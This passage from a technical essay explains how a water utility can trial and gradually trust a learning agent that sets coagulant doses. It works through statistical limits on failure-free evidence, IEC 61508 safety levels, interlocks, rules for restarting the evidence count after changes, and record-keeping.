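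Shadow mode can also hide a run of bad decisions. Suppose the invented plant's agent chooses to cut the dose by 0.5 mg/L every five minutes. If the agent were in control, the dose would fall from 10 mg/L to 8 mg/L after four cuts. In shadow mode the real dose stays at 10 mg/L, so the log shows only repeated requests for 9.5 mg/L, which look harmless.

Advisory mode shows the results of an agent's advice only when operators accept it. If they accept 95% of recommendations in clear water and 40% in muddy water, the plant will learn less about the agent's judgement in muddy water. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. When the software brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't prove braking was necessary, so researchers have to reconstruct what would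 have happened otherwise. Water operators can check rejected advice more easily, by running a jar test of the rejected dose on a sample of the water.

Closed-loop mode within narrow limits is the first test of the agent's own decisions in sequence, but the limits can hide a fault. An agent confined to between 9.5 and 10.5 mg/L could request 6 all day and the water would still be good, because the pump would deliver 9.5. If the utility lowered the floor to 8 on the strength of that record, the dose would soon drop to 8. Staff should review the doses the agent requested as well as those the pump delivered.

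### What failure-free running proves

Suppose that dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $\lambda$ gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$\lambda_{95}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For the 840 hours of the first ENEOS run, the upper bound on the failure rate is one failure in 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. An agent that failed that often would still run for 840 hours without a failure one time in 20. Four years without a failure, or about 35,000 hours, lowers the bound to one failure in roughly 11,700 hours, or 16 months. The agent's true rate may be far lower, but the running time alone isn't enough to establish that.

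Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same 300,000 hours, and 460,000 hours for 99% confidence. A single failure would raise the requirement from 34 years to about 54. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) likewise found that each additional failure calls for significantly more testing.

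In principle, 34 plants could collect the hours in one year. But Ladkin and Littlewood set strict conditions for the calculation: the failure rate must be constant, future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, and somebody must have detected every failure. All three are hard to meet at a river plant. The spring melt is riskier than midwinter, no two rivers are the same, and a slightly low dose that let a few parasites through might never be noticed.

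For the hardest conditions, it makes more sense to count spring melts than hours. Four years contain four melts. If the agent has a chance $p$ of failing in each, the chance of four clean melts is $(1-p)^4$, which is 5% when $p$ is 53%. A record of four clean melts is therefore consistent with an agent that fails in half of them. Showing a failure rate below one melt in ten would take about 30 clean melts.

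Counting decisions would exaggerate the evidence even more, because on a quiet winter day the invented plant's agent makes almost the same decision 288 times. Salako and Zhao developed methods for related tests like these and found that treating them as independent is still cautious in some cases, but an assessor can't assume that it is cautious in any particular case.

Evidence from outside the trial can shorten it. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), an assessor who is already fairly confident in a system may be able to reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. That confidence is easier to justify for a short feedforward rule, which an engineer can read and check, than for a neural network.

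### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which specify how reliable a safety system must be. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists the ranges below, and the last column applies the $3/n$ rule to the upper end of each hourly range.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously | Failure-free running to show this at 95% |
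|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 34,000 years |

The levels also set requirements for design, software development and testing, so no system can reach one through running time alone. Ordinary control systems fall outside the scale. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, allows them to claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Anyone who relies on a lower rate has to treat the controller as a safety system. Four trouble-free years at ENEOS fall well short of proving even the limit for ordinary controllers.

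A learning agent can't simply become a safety system either. Lundteigen explains that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI, partly because an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data and partly because its behaviour is hard to predict. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a third edition. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* shows that voting on one part, which revises the guidance on software "proven in use", closed on 13 November 2026. The draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, would cover one class of AI software only in combination with extra requirements from another standard.

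### How interlocks reduce what the agent must prove

A plant doesn't need an agent that meets these levels if something else stops the harm. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank rises too high once a year. An electronic shutdown that fails one time in 100 and a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in 10 together reduce the frequency of harm to once in 1,000 years.

The same arithmetic shows how much the invented plant's agent has to prove. Suppose the utility will accept unsafe water reaching the reservoir once in 1,000 years:

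- With no other safeguard, the agent would need 3,000 failure-free years.
- With an interlock that fails one time in 100, the agent may fail once in 10 years, which takes 30 failure-free years to show.
- With a second safeguard that fails one time in 10, the agent may fail once a year, which takes three.

The second safeguard could be an operator who responds to an alarm, since HSE's typical figure is that a person fails to act correctly one time in 10. That figure assumes a well-designed system, and an operator who is out of practice or a long drive away may do worse. The safeguards' failure rates also can't simply be multiplied if the safeguards share a turbidity meter.

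An interlock is much easier to test than an agent. Showing that either one fails less than one time in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure. Staff can run that many on an interlock by feeding it a false high reading, but they can't arrange 300 spring melts to test an agent. They should spread some of the interlock trials over the year, because an afternoon of testing won't reveal a valve that sticks after months of disuse.

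### When the count must restart

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Under a strict reading of this rule, an agent that updates its policy every night can never accumulate more than 24 failure-free hours, which is only enough to support a claim that it fails at most once every 8 hours on average.

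This strict rule probably discards too much evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe methods that carry over some evidence from before a change when there is good reason to think it was an improvement. Replaying the last melt through the old and new policies might provide part of that reason, but if the two policies choose very different doses, the old record is of little use.

| Change | What starts again | What the plant can keep |
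|---|---|---|
| New policy | The agent's count for every season | Evidence for the limits, fallback and interlock |
| First time in a new season | A separate count for that season | The counts for other seasons |
| New or moved sensor | The agent's count, and tests of any safeguard that uses the sensor | Evidence for safeguards that don't use it |
| New coagulant | The agent's count, and tests of the dose limits and feedforward rule | Tests of the interlock's meter and valve |

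An agent that reads more than a hundred sensor channels could easily depend on one that nobody considers important. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. After replacing even a minor sensor, such as a temperature probe, a plant could return the agent to shadow mode for a few days and check whether its requests change.

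A new chemical needs the longest restart, and the timing of the change matters too. Milwaukee switched in September, so its operators had only about six months before the spring melt. If a plant can choose when to change its coagulant, it should do so just after a melt, so that operators have most of a year to learn before the next one.

### Widening and narrowing the limits

No plant can wait 34 years, so its decision should depend mainly on how much harm the agent could do before another safeguard acts. The invented plant might first keep the agent within 0.5 mg/L of the feedforward rule's dose, then within 1 mg/L, then within 2 mg/L, always inside the outer limits of 8 and 14 mg/L. If the agent performed well over a winter, the utility would widen the range for winter water only. Above 40 NTU, the agent would stay within 0.5 mg/L of the rule until it had operated during a melt.

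Salako and Muhammad describe Bishop and others' similar approach to self-driving cars, in which limiting early use contains the risk while safe operation builds up evidence for allowing more use.

The utility should write down its conditions for each step before the trial begins, so that nobody relaxes them because the savings look good. The conditions should require that the agent has used less coagulant than the feedforward rule for the same water quality over a whole season, and that jar tests support its requests, including those that the limits blocked. They should also require that every handover has an explanation and that staff have recently tested the stop command. The utility should change one thing at a time, because if it widens the dose range and hands over backwashing in the same week, it may not be able to tell which change fouled the membrane.

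For coagulant, waiting for more evidence usually costs little. If the hypothetical plant spends $100,000 a year on coagulant and the next step would save another 5%, a year's delay costs $5,000.

Narrowing the limits should need far less evidence than widening them. The agent should go back to the previous range at once after any of these events:

- the interlock closes because of a dose the agent chose
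- filtered water becomes much cloudier than the agent predicted
- operators override the agent in the same direction three times in a week
- somebody changes the policy, a sensor or the coagulant

The investigation can come after the reversal. Some reversals will turn out to be unnecessary, and if that happens every week, staff will start to ignore the rule, so the utility should review the thresholds once a year. An operator should also be able to narrow the agent's range at any time, even if no threshold has been met.

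Time spent at a limit is harder to interpret. An agent that sits at the bottom of its range for 30% of the winter may have found a real saving that the limit blocks, or its reward may leave something out, as Liu's first reward left out chlorine. A jar test at a slightly lower dose can help tell these apart, but it won't detect problems it doesn't measure.

### Which records to publish

The evidence should include the type of each failure as well as the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad show that records without the type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their example, the software can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Similarly, two water plants might each report 12 overrides in a year, but operators at one lowered the dose to save coagulant, while operators at the other raised it because the water was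 turning cloudy. The second plant has a much more serious problem.

A useful public record would cover four kinds of event:

| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| Overrides | The dose requested, the dose the operator chose, the reason and any jar test of the rejected dose |
| Time at limits | Hours at the floor and at the ceiling, listed separately, with the river's turbidity |
| Handovers | The cause, who or what took over, and how long a person took to accept control |
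| Near misses | Each time only one safeguard was left between the agent's mistake and the town |

The utility should also record the policy version and the plant's operating mode in each entry, and report the totals with the number of hours the agent was in control in each season. Twelve overrides in 8,000 hours mean something different from 12 in a two-week melt. The utility should define a near miss in advance, for example as filtered water above 0.2 NTU when the interlock closes at 0.3. Otherwise, a plant where staff look hard for near misses will appear more dangerous than one where they don't.
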